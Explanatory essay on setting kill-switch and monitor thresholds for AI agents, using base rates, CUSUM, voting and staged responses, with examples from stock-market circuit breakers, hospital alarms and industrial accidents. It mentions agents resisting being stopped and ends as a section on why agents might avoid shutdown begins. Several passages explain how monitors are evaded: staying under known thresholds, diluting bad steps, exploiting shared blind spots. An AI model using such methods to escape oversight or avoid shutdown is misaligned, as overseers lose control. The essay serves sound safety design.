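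Failures made up 11 to 14 percent of attempts with the two main robot models. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the start would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 percent. A real monitor tuned for a 5 percent false-alarm rate had a rate of about 7 percent on new attempts. With one of the robot models, it raised the cost of each completed task by about 28 percent compared with never intervening. All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, so nothing was damaged. If a robot arm were about to hit somebody, M would be far larger and the answer would change.

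False alarms matter less when little is lost by restarting. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts software agents whose runs look unpromising. The system cut the amount of text the agents used by 15 to 20 percent, even with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

### Using the base rate

A monitor usually supplies a signal, not a probability. To get from one to the other, the company needs the base rate, b, which is how common emergencies are among all the runs it checks. It also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is in emergencies than in harmless runs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an emergency after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The company should therefore stop when

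likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − b)/b.

The first factor is the relative cost of the two mistakes, and the second is the odds against an emergency before the monitor has seen anything. If 1 run in 100,000 is dangerous, and the costs are again $50 and $100,000, the signal has to be about 50 times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones. If a false stop costs $500, it has to be about 500 times as common. (The likelihood ratio at a given score is also the slope of the ROC curve there, so this rule picks out a point on the curve.)

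Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. At a sensitive setting, the company's monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous runs and flags 0.1 percent of safe ones. At a less sensitive setting, it catches 80 percent of dangerous runs and flags 0.001 percent of safe ones. Every alarm stops the run, and each dangerous run the monitor misses costs the company $100,000.

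| Per day | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous runs missed, on average | 0.1 | 2 |
| False stops | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 1% | 44% |
| Total cost if a false stop costs $50 | $60,000 | $200,500 |
| Total cost if a false stop costs $500 | $510,000 | $205,000 |

Both settings are better than having no switch, which would cost $1 million a day. The sensitive setting is much cheaper than the other when a false stop costs $50, although many people would reject it on learning that 99 of every 100 stops are mistakes. It is much more expensive when a false stop costs $500, and the two settings cost the same at about $192 per false stop.

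At $500 per false stop, the rule puts the threshold at about 0.5 percent. Compared with the strict setting, the sensitive one makes 992 more stops a day and catches 1.9 more dangerous runs, so only 0.19 percent of the extra stops are justified, well below the threshold. Across all of the sensitive setting's stops, 1 percent are justified, which is above the threshold, but the rule applies to each run, and that average includes the easy cases that the strict setting would also have caught. A company choosing between settings should therefore look at what the extra stops achieve.

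When real events are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 0.1 percent, a rate people easily take to mean that 99.9 percent of alarms are real. Axelsson pointed out this mistake in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) use typical figures of a million log records a day and one or two intrusions that leave ten records each. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 records would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

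Some designers ignore both the relative harm of the two errors and how rare dangerous runs are. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025) proposes a kill switch for agents and sets its central threshold to maximize Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, J is higher for the sensitive setting, however much harm each error does, because the other setting lowers the hit rate by 19 points and the false-alarm rate by less than that. If 1 run in 100,000 is dangerous, maximizing J minimizes expected harm only when a missed stop does about 100,000 times as much harm as a false one. The proposal adds an uncertain zone around the threshold, where the agent can ask for human help. But it sets the threshold from about 20 labeled examples, far too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

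### Repeated checks on the same run

A monitor may check a long-running agent hundreds of times. If a run includes 500 independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a harmless run has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of passing them all. The monitor halts the other 39 percent of harmless runs. If the 0.1 percent rate in the company example applied to each check instead of each run, the company would have about 394,000 false stops a day, not 1,000. To keep the rate at 0.1 percent per run, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 500,000.

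Real checks are rarely independent. One harmless but unusual run may set off thirty alarms while the next thirty runs set off none, in which case the monitor halts fewer runs than the calculation suggests. Gao shows that the false-alarm rate per run can't be calculated from the rate per check without knowing how the checks depend on each other. In this example, the monitor could halt anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent of harmless runs. To find the actual rate, the company has to count how many harmless runs the monitor halts.

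*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that flags an agent's calls when the agent seems about to leak information. A threshold set per call suits an operator who sends each flag to a reviewer. The paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting the agent, set so that few episodes contain any false alarm. At that threshold, the monitor caught only 26 percent of leaking episodes by the first leak.

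Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch a dangerous run, and some methods can accumulate evidence across checks instead of judging each one separately.

### Error rates and base rates that nobody knows

A company may not have the numbers it needs to apply this rule. Suppose a false stop costs $50, and the company chooses the sensitive setting because it expects 10 dangerous runs a day. If there is only one, the sensitive setting costs $51,000 a day and the strict one $20,500. The sensitive setting is cheaper only above about 2.6 dangerous runs a day, and a company that hasn't had an incident can't easily tell whether it has two a day or ten.

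Anthropic searched about 481 million of its transcripts and found four serious incidents. The search may have missed some, but it suggests that emergencies can be much rarer than in the example. Perez notes that no real-world base rates exist for agents that resist being stopped. Experiments show that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

A company can still compare settings across a range of guesses about the base rate. If the same setting is best whether there is one dangerous run a day or a hundred, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If the best setting changes within the plausible range, a better estimate of the base rate could be more useful than a better monitor.

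The error rates are uncertain too. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The same formula requires about 3,000 cases for the sensitive setting's 0.1 percent and about 300,000 for the strict setting's 0.001 percent. A company with a million runs a day has enough cases, but somebody has to check that they were harmless. Hit rates are harder to establish because dangerous runs are scarce. A monitor that has caught all ten known emergencies could have a true hit rate as low as 74 percent.

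Both rates can also change when the work changes. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a 10 percent false alarm rate produced 19 to 20 percent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as cleaning up old code branches and canceling tasks. The classifier missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 20 percent of the acceptable ones. The outside test used harder cases and had another model judge most of the answers, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. A company considering such a classifier should test it on its own agents' work before relying on either figure.

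### Catastrophic losses

The formula gives a strange result when a missed stop could be catastrophic. Suppose M is $10 billion and a false stop costs $500. The threshold is then 1 in 20 million. If 1 run in 100,000 is dangerous, every run's probability of being dangerous is above the threshold before the monitor has seen anything, so the company shouldn't run the agent at all.

That is sometimes right, but more often the company has put very different emergencies into one category. If only one dangerous run in a million could cause a $10 billion loss, that possibility adds $10,000 to the average M. The company can set a low threshold for the few actions that could cause such a loss, or require a person to approve them, and keep an ordinary threshold for everything else.

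Averages are still a poor guide to losses that nobody can recover from. A company can absorb a thousand $500 mistakes, but it can't average out a loss that bankrupts it, and many people reasonably object to putting a dollar figure on deaths. One alternative is to set the highest tolerable miss rate and accept however many false stops result. This avoids putting a price on M, but the company still has to know its miss rate, and it can estimate that rate only from staged tests when the kind of catastrophe has never happened.

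The company also has reason to stop an agent before the evidence is complete if the agent might do irreversible harm. If it halts the agent for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong, it loses only those ten minutes, whereas waiting that long for better evidence could allow permanent harm. This argument is weaker when the stop itself can do irreversible damage, for example by cutting off a system that controls a hospital's equipment.

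### Who pays for each mistake

So far, F and M have included everybody's costs, but whoever sets the threshold may not pay all of them. Suppose the company in the example bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed stop, and outsiders bear the rest. At $50 per false stop, the company's daily cost is $51,000 with the sensitive setting and $20,500 with the strict one, so it chooses the strict one. The total daily cost, including outsiders' losses, is $60,000 with the sensitive setting and $200,500 with the strict one. The company's choice therefore saves it $30,500 a day but raises the total cost by $140,500.

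The losses were split similarly in OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI would have lost some testing time by stopping the hacking test after the June alert, while the later attack hit Hugging Face. Making operators pay for the damage their agents do to others would give them a reason to lower their thresholds. A legal minimum for sensitivity would too, though a regulator would have trouble choosing one without knowing each company's costs.

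By contrast, an official who is blamed for disasters but not for the jobs lost in a shutdown will tend to shut down too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs disappeared on the Gulf Coast. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the original order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The moratorium may still have been justified, since another blowout could have done more harm.

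### Manipulated signals

The likelihood ratio comes from past cases, and someone who knows the threshold can make the next case look different. A criminal who learns that the wholesaler's limit is five payments an hour can have the agent make only four. The monitor will then miss all of his frauds, though it will still catch careless ones at the old rate.

People can also set off alarms on purpose. Perez reports that one English train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A competitor could similarly set off the wholesaler's alarm by sending its agent harmless but unusual requests every morning, and a lower threshold would make this easier.

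A company should therefore estimate its error rates for deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor as well as for accidents. It also helps to use signals that are hard to fake, such as the bank's own records, and to keep the exact threshold secret.

### When people stop responding to alarms

Hospitals have long experience with oversensitive monitors. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. On the general ward, 99 percent of the alarms about patients' conditions required no action, as did 87 percent in intensive care.

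In one study, when no clinician was in the room, nurses responded more slowly to potentially critical alarms if the same patient had set off many needless alarms in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, ward | Estimated response time, intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
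| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The ward estimates come from a statistical model. The raw times show that for patients with 80 or more needless alarms, nurses responded to half of the later alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than for patients with the fewest needless alarms. But they took more than 57 minutes to respond to a quarter of those alarms. Frequent false alarms seem to have mattered mainly by making the longest delays, which are the most dangerous, much longer.

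The study was small and couldn't adjust for workload, so the link between needless alarms and slow responses may have other causes. HealthDay reports that a later study at the same hospital covered 11,745 alarms, 50 of them critical, and that nurses responded to the critical ones in about a minute on average. For the others, the average was 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The nurses evidently still listened to alarms but had learned which ones mattered. This works as long as they can recognize a real emergency from its alarm.

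Perez describes a toxic gas release in 2014 at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. High-pressure alarms went off, but the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, and four workers died.

People who supervise AI agents seem to check requests less carefully as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone is little evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also tested 1,053 people by placing a dangerous command among the routine ones each received. Hyrax, summarizing the results, reports that 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked the command about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of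 the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic classifier, but this decline is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

Fatigue can reverse the benefit of a sensitive threshold. Suppose the company in the example has people confirm each alarm before stopping a run. With the sensitive setting, they receive about 1,010 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. If the reviewers get careless and recognize only 70 percent of the dangerous runs among those alarms, the company catches 69 percent of all dangerous runs. With the strict setting, there are only 18 alarms a day. If the reviewers recognize 95 percent of the dangerous runs among them, the company catches 76 percent overall. In that case, the less sensitive monitor leads to fewer missed emergencies as well as fewer false alarms.

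People who tire of an automatic switch's interruptions can weaken it. Hospital staff who are tired of alarms may reset them to unsafe limits or turn them off, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. The manager who told the invoice agent to fix whatever kept interrupting payments did much the same. A company should therefore record every change to a threshold and treat frequent requests to bypass the switch as evidence that the threshold is too low.

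Small changes in a threshold can greatly change the number of alarms. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital. Half of the babies' blood-oxygen readings were outside the default limits, and 87 percent of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. They cite earlier research in which changing the lower limit by two points cut alarms by up to half, and waiting 15 seconds before sounding an alarm cut them by 70 percent. That delay does little harm when a baby's oxygen level dips briefly, but it would be too long to stop an AI agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

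### Whether to lean toward stopping

One reason to lean toward stopping is that a paused agent can usually resume, whereas stolen money and leaked data may be impossible to recover. Another is that people seem reluctant to stop something already under way. Perez notes that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. His analysis of 1,213 AI incidents found no stop in about 80 percent of them. That figure can't show that stops are too rare overall, because a database of harmful incidents leaves out most false stops and most cases where someone prevented harm. The pilot figure is better evidence of reluctance, because the rule was clear and pilots usually carried on anyway.

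False stops can do far more harm than the few minutes of lost work that designers tend to count. They delay the people who depend on the agent, give attackers a way to disrupt a business, and lead staff to ignore the alarm. They may also affect whether a capable agent has a reason to avoid its switch.

A low threshold makes sense for a stop that is narrow, brief and easy to reverse, such as suspending one agent's access to the bank while somebody makes a phone call. The same level of suspicion doesn't justify withdrawing a model that thousands of organizations rely on. Even a company with only one kind of stop can justify a lower threshold by making false stops cheaper. If the company in the example cut the cost of each false stop from $500 to $50 by saving work more often and practicing restarts, it could switch from the strict setting to the sensitive one. Its daily losses would fall from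 $205,000 to $60,000, and it would miss one dangerous run every ten days instead of two every day.

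## Staged responses, voting and accumulated evidence

Stock exchanges, chemical plants and factories have all had to weigh false stops against missed emergencies, and each has found a way to ease the trade-off. Exchanges halt trading in stages. Chemical plants use votes from several sensors to decide whether to shut down. Factories add up weak signs of trouble until the total is convincing. A company that runs agents can use all three methods, though each has drawbacks.

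### A ladder of measures

A company that suspects its agent can slow it down, then restrict what it may do, then pause it and finally shut it down. Suppose a fraud like the nine forged notices would cost the wholesaler $100,000 if nobody intervened. The wholesaler has estimated what each measure would cost if the suspicion were wrong, and what it would still lose if the suspicion were right.

| Measure | Cost if there is no emergency | Loss if there is one | Best choice when the chance of an emergency is |
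| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $0 | $100,000 | below 0.025% |
| Slow the agent for an hour | $10 | $60,000 | 0.025% to 0.1% |
| Hold payments to new accounts and phone the suppliers | $50 | $20,000 | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| Pause the agent | $500 | $5,000 | 2.9% to 53% |
| Shut down every agent that uses the bank | $5,000 | $1,000 | above 53% |

The last column applies the cost rule for a single stop to each step up the ladder. Pausing the agent costs $450 more than holding payments if there is no emergency and saves $15,000 more if there is one, so pausing makes sense when the probability of an emergency is above 450/(450 + 15,000), or 2.9 percent.

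If the wholesaler could only shut everything down, it should do so once its suspicion reaches 4.8 percent and do nothing below that. With the ladder, it acts on a suspicion of 1 in 4,000 but shuts everything down only at better than even odds, because by then a shutdown saves only $4,000 more than a pause. The milder measures let the wholesaler act earlier and make a full shutdown necessary less often.

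A ladder takes time to climb. An agent that can erase a database in nine seconds will have finished before anyone has judged whether slowing it down helped, so a strong enough signal has to trigger the top step directly. Feldgoise and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that has escaped its operator's control, which may call for several broad measures together. They also ask how anyone will verify that a measure worked. On a ladder that question comes up at every step, since the decision to go further depends on the answer. (The proposals they describe, including the AI Kill Switch Act, cover restricting a system's activities as well as halting it.)

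### How exchanges set their steps

US stock exchanges have used staged trading halts since 1988. They now halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, shows how often the exchanges have changed the thresholds.

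| Year | Falls that halted trading | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 12% and 19% | The market fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987 |
| 1997 | 5.4% and 8.5% | The old thresholds had shrunk as share prices rose |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | A 4.5% fall had set off a halt |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | A 9% fall had set off no halt |

The early thresholds shrank as a percentage of the Dow Jones index because the exchanges had fixed them in points and the index rose. The 350-point threshold was 5.4 percent of the index in January 1997 and 4.5 percent by October. The wholesaler's limit of five payments an hour will likewise become tighter relative to normal activity if the business grows and nobody adjusts it.

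On October 27, 1997, the 350-point halt was triggered for the first time. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence that trading had been breaking down, so by their standard it was a false stop. The Working Group adds that the halts may have encouraged selling, because the two thresholds were low and close together and the second one ended trading for the day.

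### Five seconds in 2010 and 45 minutes in 2012

The higher thresholds set in 1998 then missed a real breakdown. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company's automated program started selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. It sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Within 13 minutes the contract had lost 5.1 percent and buyers had almost disappeared. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract gained 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

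The market-wide halt played no part in this recovery from the Flash Crash. The Dow fell about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent threshold. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have triggered a halt, because the rules at the time didn't allow that halt after 2:30 p.m.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) recommend more short pauses like this one, each followed by an orderly reopening. One recovery is weak evidence that pauses work, since buyers might have returned without one. But a five-second pause does so little harm that it is worth using even on quite weak suspicion. The main limitation of this pause was that it covered only one contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Regulators later added halts for individual shares.

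Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no staged responses for the system that failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had updated seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth still held old code that was supposed to stop buying or selling once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter this code relied on, and they never retested the code. When trading opened, the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

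From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails naming the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up holding about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they built up at a steady rate in that account, the account passed its limit within a second.

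Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but it had no procedure for halting the order system. Its technicians tried to repair the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too.

A ten-minute pause would have lost Knight some business, but the fault was costing it about $10 million a minute. When a system or agent can do more damage in a minute than it earns in a day, the first stage of the response should be a pause, and diagnosis can come afterward.

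### Whether a nearby halt speeds the fall

China's stock market circuit breaker shows how a ladder can go wrong. In January 2016, the country's regulator introduced a 15-minute halt when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On January 4, the rule's first day, the market hit both thresholds, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the index was down 5 percent at 9:42 a.m. It reached 7 percent two minutes after the halt ended, and trading was over by 9:59. The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the halts weren't the main cause of the slump but had a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as the market nears a threshold and so push it there.

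Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how this could happen even among rational investors. Their model has an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about how fast a company will grow. The optimist borrows to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because he can sell some shares whenever the price falls. If the market closes, he can't sell, and a further fall could leave him unable to repay. He therefore has to repay everything he has borrowed before the halt.

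When trading halts, the price has to fall to what the pessimist would pay, however little of the total wealth the pessimist owns. Investors expect this, so the optimist starts selling earlier. The price drops and swings more widely, and the market becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the halt rule. The effect is negligible when the threshold is far away. The model leaves out panics and missing information, the problems halts are meant to solve, so it measures the harm a halt does but not the good it might do.

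The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey summarizes the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings also grew faster the closer the market got. These results fit the model, but prices tend to swing more in any steep fall, so the pattern alone can't prove that the approaching halt caused it.

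The American exchanges disagree. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent halt took effect on four days. The Working Group notes that the market kept falling after each halt, to between 8 and 12.2 percent below the previous close, but never reached the next threshold at 13 percent. It concludes that neither threshold acted as a magnet. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders became less aggressive just before the halts.

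Both bodies represent organizations that operate these halts, and the episode is also a weak test. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, because prices had already dropped overnight. That left investors no time to rush to sell before trading stopped. Only the March 18 halt matched the situation in the model, with the market sliding toward the threshold for a couple of hours while investors could watch.

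Studies of China find more support for the magnet effect, but they cover only four days of trading under the rule. *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found that both the Shanghai index and individual shares were drawn downward. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that sudden jumps in index futures became more likely just before a halt, but the chance of a price fall and the general level of volatility stayed steady. The market also faced real bad news that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. A magnet effect seems likely where the steps are narrow and the last one is drastic, as in China and in the US in 1997. For the wider American steps, the evidence is unconvincing in either direction.

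People who depend on an agent could behave in the same way. If the wholesaler's staff know that a slowed agent is often paused an hour later, they will push their urgent payments through while they can, and so will a criminal who notices the delay. Leaving more room between steps and making the last step less final both help.

The 2017 paper also warns that records from before a halt existed make it look as if the threshold will rarely be reached, because they don't include people's reactions to the halt. A company that set its thresholds using old logs should check them again once the switch is in use.

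Chen also told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious dysfunction in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches the related theoretical conclusion that a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by price. The equivalent for an AI agent is to monitor signs of malfunction, such as payments that match no order, as well as its spending.

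The stock exchanges test their halts four times a year, but a halt can still leave gaps. In March 2020 they stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares, all on time, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange learned of each halt from a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays, and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades. A company that tries to pause agents on several platforms at once will probably do worse on its first attempt.

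### Letting monitors vote

Voting makes false stops less frequent, whereas a ladder of responses makes them less disruptive. A chemical plant's safety system often has three sensors measuring the same pressure and shuts the plant down when any two of them indicate danger, so a single broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Suppose each monitor misses 1 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases, and suppose their errors are independent.

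| Rule for stopping | Missed emergencies | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With "any one of two", the system misses an emergency only if both monitors miss it, which happens 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, of the time. It stops falsely if either monitor gives a false alarm, which happens 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, of the time. Requiring both monitors to agree swaps the two figures. Switching between these rules trades one error for the other, much as moving a threshold does.

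The "two of three" rule improves both error rates, since it goes wrong only if at least two monitors do. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. Plant engineers also like this arrangement because they can remove one sensor for testing and still have two working.

The company has to pay for three monitors, and it can't stop anything until the second vote. The improvement may also be too small, since a company with a million harmless runs a day would still have about 300 false stops.

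### When monitors fail together

The table is accurate only if the monitors fail independently, and often they don't. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a test flight crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air. Workers had rinsed the plane a few days earlier without protecting the sensors, and water froze inside two of them during the flight. The two frozen sensors agreed with each other, so the flight computers discarded the reading from the third, which was correct.

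Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each monitor still misses 1 percent of emergencies, but a tenth of those misses come from a blind spot that all the monitors share. The miss rate for "two of three" rises from 0.03 to 0.12 percent, and for "any one of two" it rises from 0.01 to 0.11 percent. If half of the misses are shared, both rules miss about 0.5 percent of emergencies. If all the misses are shared, both rules miss 1 percent, the same as one monitor alone. Adding monitors hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the shared misses.

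Monitors built on language models are likely to share blind spots, because developers train their models on much of the same text and a company may give all three monitors the same instructions. A disguise that gets past one will then probably get past the others. The monitors may also share incomplete evidence. If they all read one log that omits a tenth of what the agent does, voting cannot recover the missing tenth. Three models reading the invoice agent's reasoning would all have missed the forged notices, because that reasoning treated the notices as genuine.

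False alarms can also have a common cause. When two banks merge, every monitor that watches for new accounts will raise an alarm at once, so requiring two votes won't prevent the false stop.

Varying the evidence therefore helps more than adding another model. The wholesaler could combine a count from the bank's log, a model that reads the agent's reasoning, and a phone call to check each new account number. For the same reason, the Working Group recommended that an independent organization also calculate the S&P 500, so that the market-wide halts wouldn't depend on a single calculation.

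A company can test for shared blind spots by running its monitors on the same staged emergencies. If two monitors each miss 10 cases out of 1,000 and their misses are independent, they should share only about 0.1 misses on average. Even three shared misses would be a clear sign that the monitors tend to fail on the same cases. Staged tests reveal only blind spots the testers think to look for, so the true overlap may be larger.

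Voting also discards how far each monitor's score is from the threshold. The first monitor in the earlier example gives harmless runs an average score of 20 and dangerous ones 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 35, it flags 6.7 percent of harmless runs and misses 6.7 percent of dangerous ones. With three independent copies, a two-of-three vote cuts both error rates to 1.3 percent. Averaging the three scores and applying the same threshold cuts them to 0.5 percent, because one very high score can outweigh two that fall slightly short. But a single faulty monitor can also outweigh the others.

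### Adding up weak evidence

One monitor can combine evidence in a similar way by checking the same agent repeatedly. A trigger that tests each step separately misses a long series of steps that are each only slightly odd. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Factories adopted it to detect machines drifting out of adjustment, and surgeons later used it to check whether a run of deaths was more than bad luck.

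CUSUM keeps a running total. At each step it adds the natural logarithm of the latest signal's likelihood ratio. If the result is below zero, it resets to zero. In symbols, with S for the total and L for the likelihood ratio at step t,

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln L(t)).

The switch trips when S reaches a threshold h. A signal that is more common in emergencies has a ratio above 1 and a positive logarithm, so it raises S, while a reassuring signal lowers S.

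Suppose a monitor scores each of an agent's steps, and trouble raises the average score by one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the amount to add is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds its normal average, minus 0.5.

| Step | Score, in standard deviations above normal | Amount added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
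| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.1 |

In normal operation the total loses 0.5 per step on average, and the reset keeps it near zero. Once trouble starts, it gains 0.5 per step on average. Without the reset, 10,000 normal steps would bring the total to about −5,000, and if the agent then went wrong, the total would take about 10,000 bad steps to get back to zero.

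If the steps are independent, the average number of steps between false alarms is at least e^h. To get at most one false alarm per million steps, the company sets h to ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. At 0.5 per step, the total takes about 28 steps (13.8/0.5) to reach h after trouble begins.

A monitor that judged each step separately would do far worse. It would need a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above normal to keep false alarms to one per million steps. Even in an emergency, scores would reach that threshold only about once in 11,500 steps.

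Whether 28 steps is fast enough depends on how much harm each step does. If an agent leaks one customer record per step, losing 28 records may be tolerable. The invoice agent makes 300 payments in an eight-hour day, so 28 payments take about 45 minutes. If each sent $8,200 to a criminal, the wholesaler would lose about $230,000 before the switch tripped. If an agent can delete a database with one command, CUSUM is useless unless that command alone provides enough evidence to cross the threshold. Such actions need a hard limit or a person's approval.

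Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but allows many more false alarms. Halving the delay to 14 steps requires halving h to 6.9, which weakens the guarantee from one false alarm per million steps to one per thousand. A monitor that extracted twice as much evidence from each step would halve the delay without any extra false alarms.

Someone who knows the method can also evade it. In the example, a bad step adds 0.5 on average and a normal one subtracts 0.5, so an attacker who keeps fewer than half of the steps bad can keep the total from climbing steadily. Harmless changes can cause false alarms. After a bank merger, payments may look suspicious for days, and the total will keep rising because the steps are no longer independent. The company also has to guess in advance what trouble looks like to calculate the likelihood ratio. If the real emergency looks different, the evidence may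 accumulate more slowly or not at all.

CUSUM works well with a ladder, because the same total can trigger a different measure at each level.

| Total | Measure | Average steps between false alarms, at least | Delay once trouble starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 | Slow the agent | 100 | 9 steps |
| 6.9 | Hold payments to new accounts | 1,000 | 14 steps |
| 9.2 | Pause the agent | 10,000 | 18 steps |
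| 13.8 | Shut down every agent that uses the bank | 1,000,000 | 28 steps |

Slowing the agent, one of the two mildest measures, gives a person more time to look, but the monitor still needs the same number of steps to reach the next level. If nobody looks, just as much money leaves the bank. The other measure, holding payments to new accounts, reduces the harm that each further step can do. A company with nobody on duty at night should therefore skip slowing the agent and start by holding those payments.

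## Whether an agent has reason to avoid being stopped

Thresholds, votes and running totals all work best when the system being watched behaves the same whether or not a switch exists. Most machines behave this way, and Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. A capable agent may take the switch into account when it plans, and the plans that score best may be the ones that avoid it, even if the agent fears nothing.

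### Why most goals favor staying on

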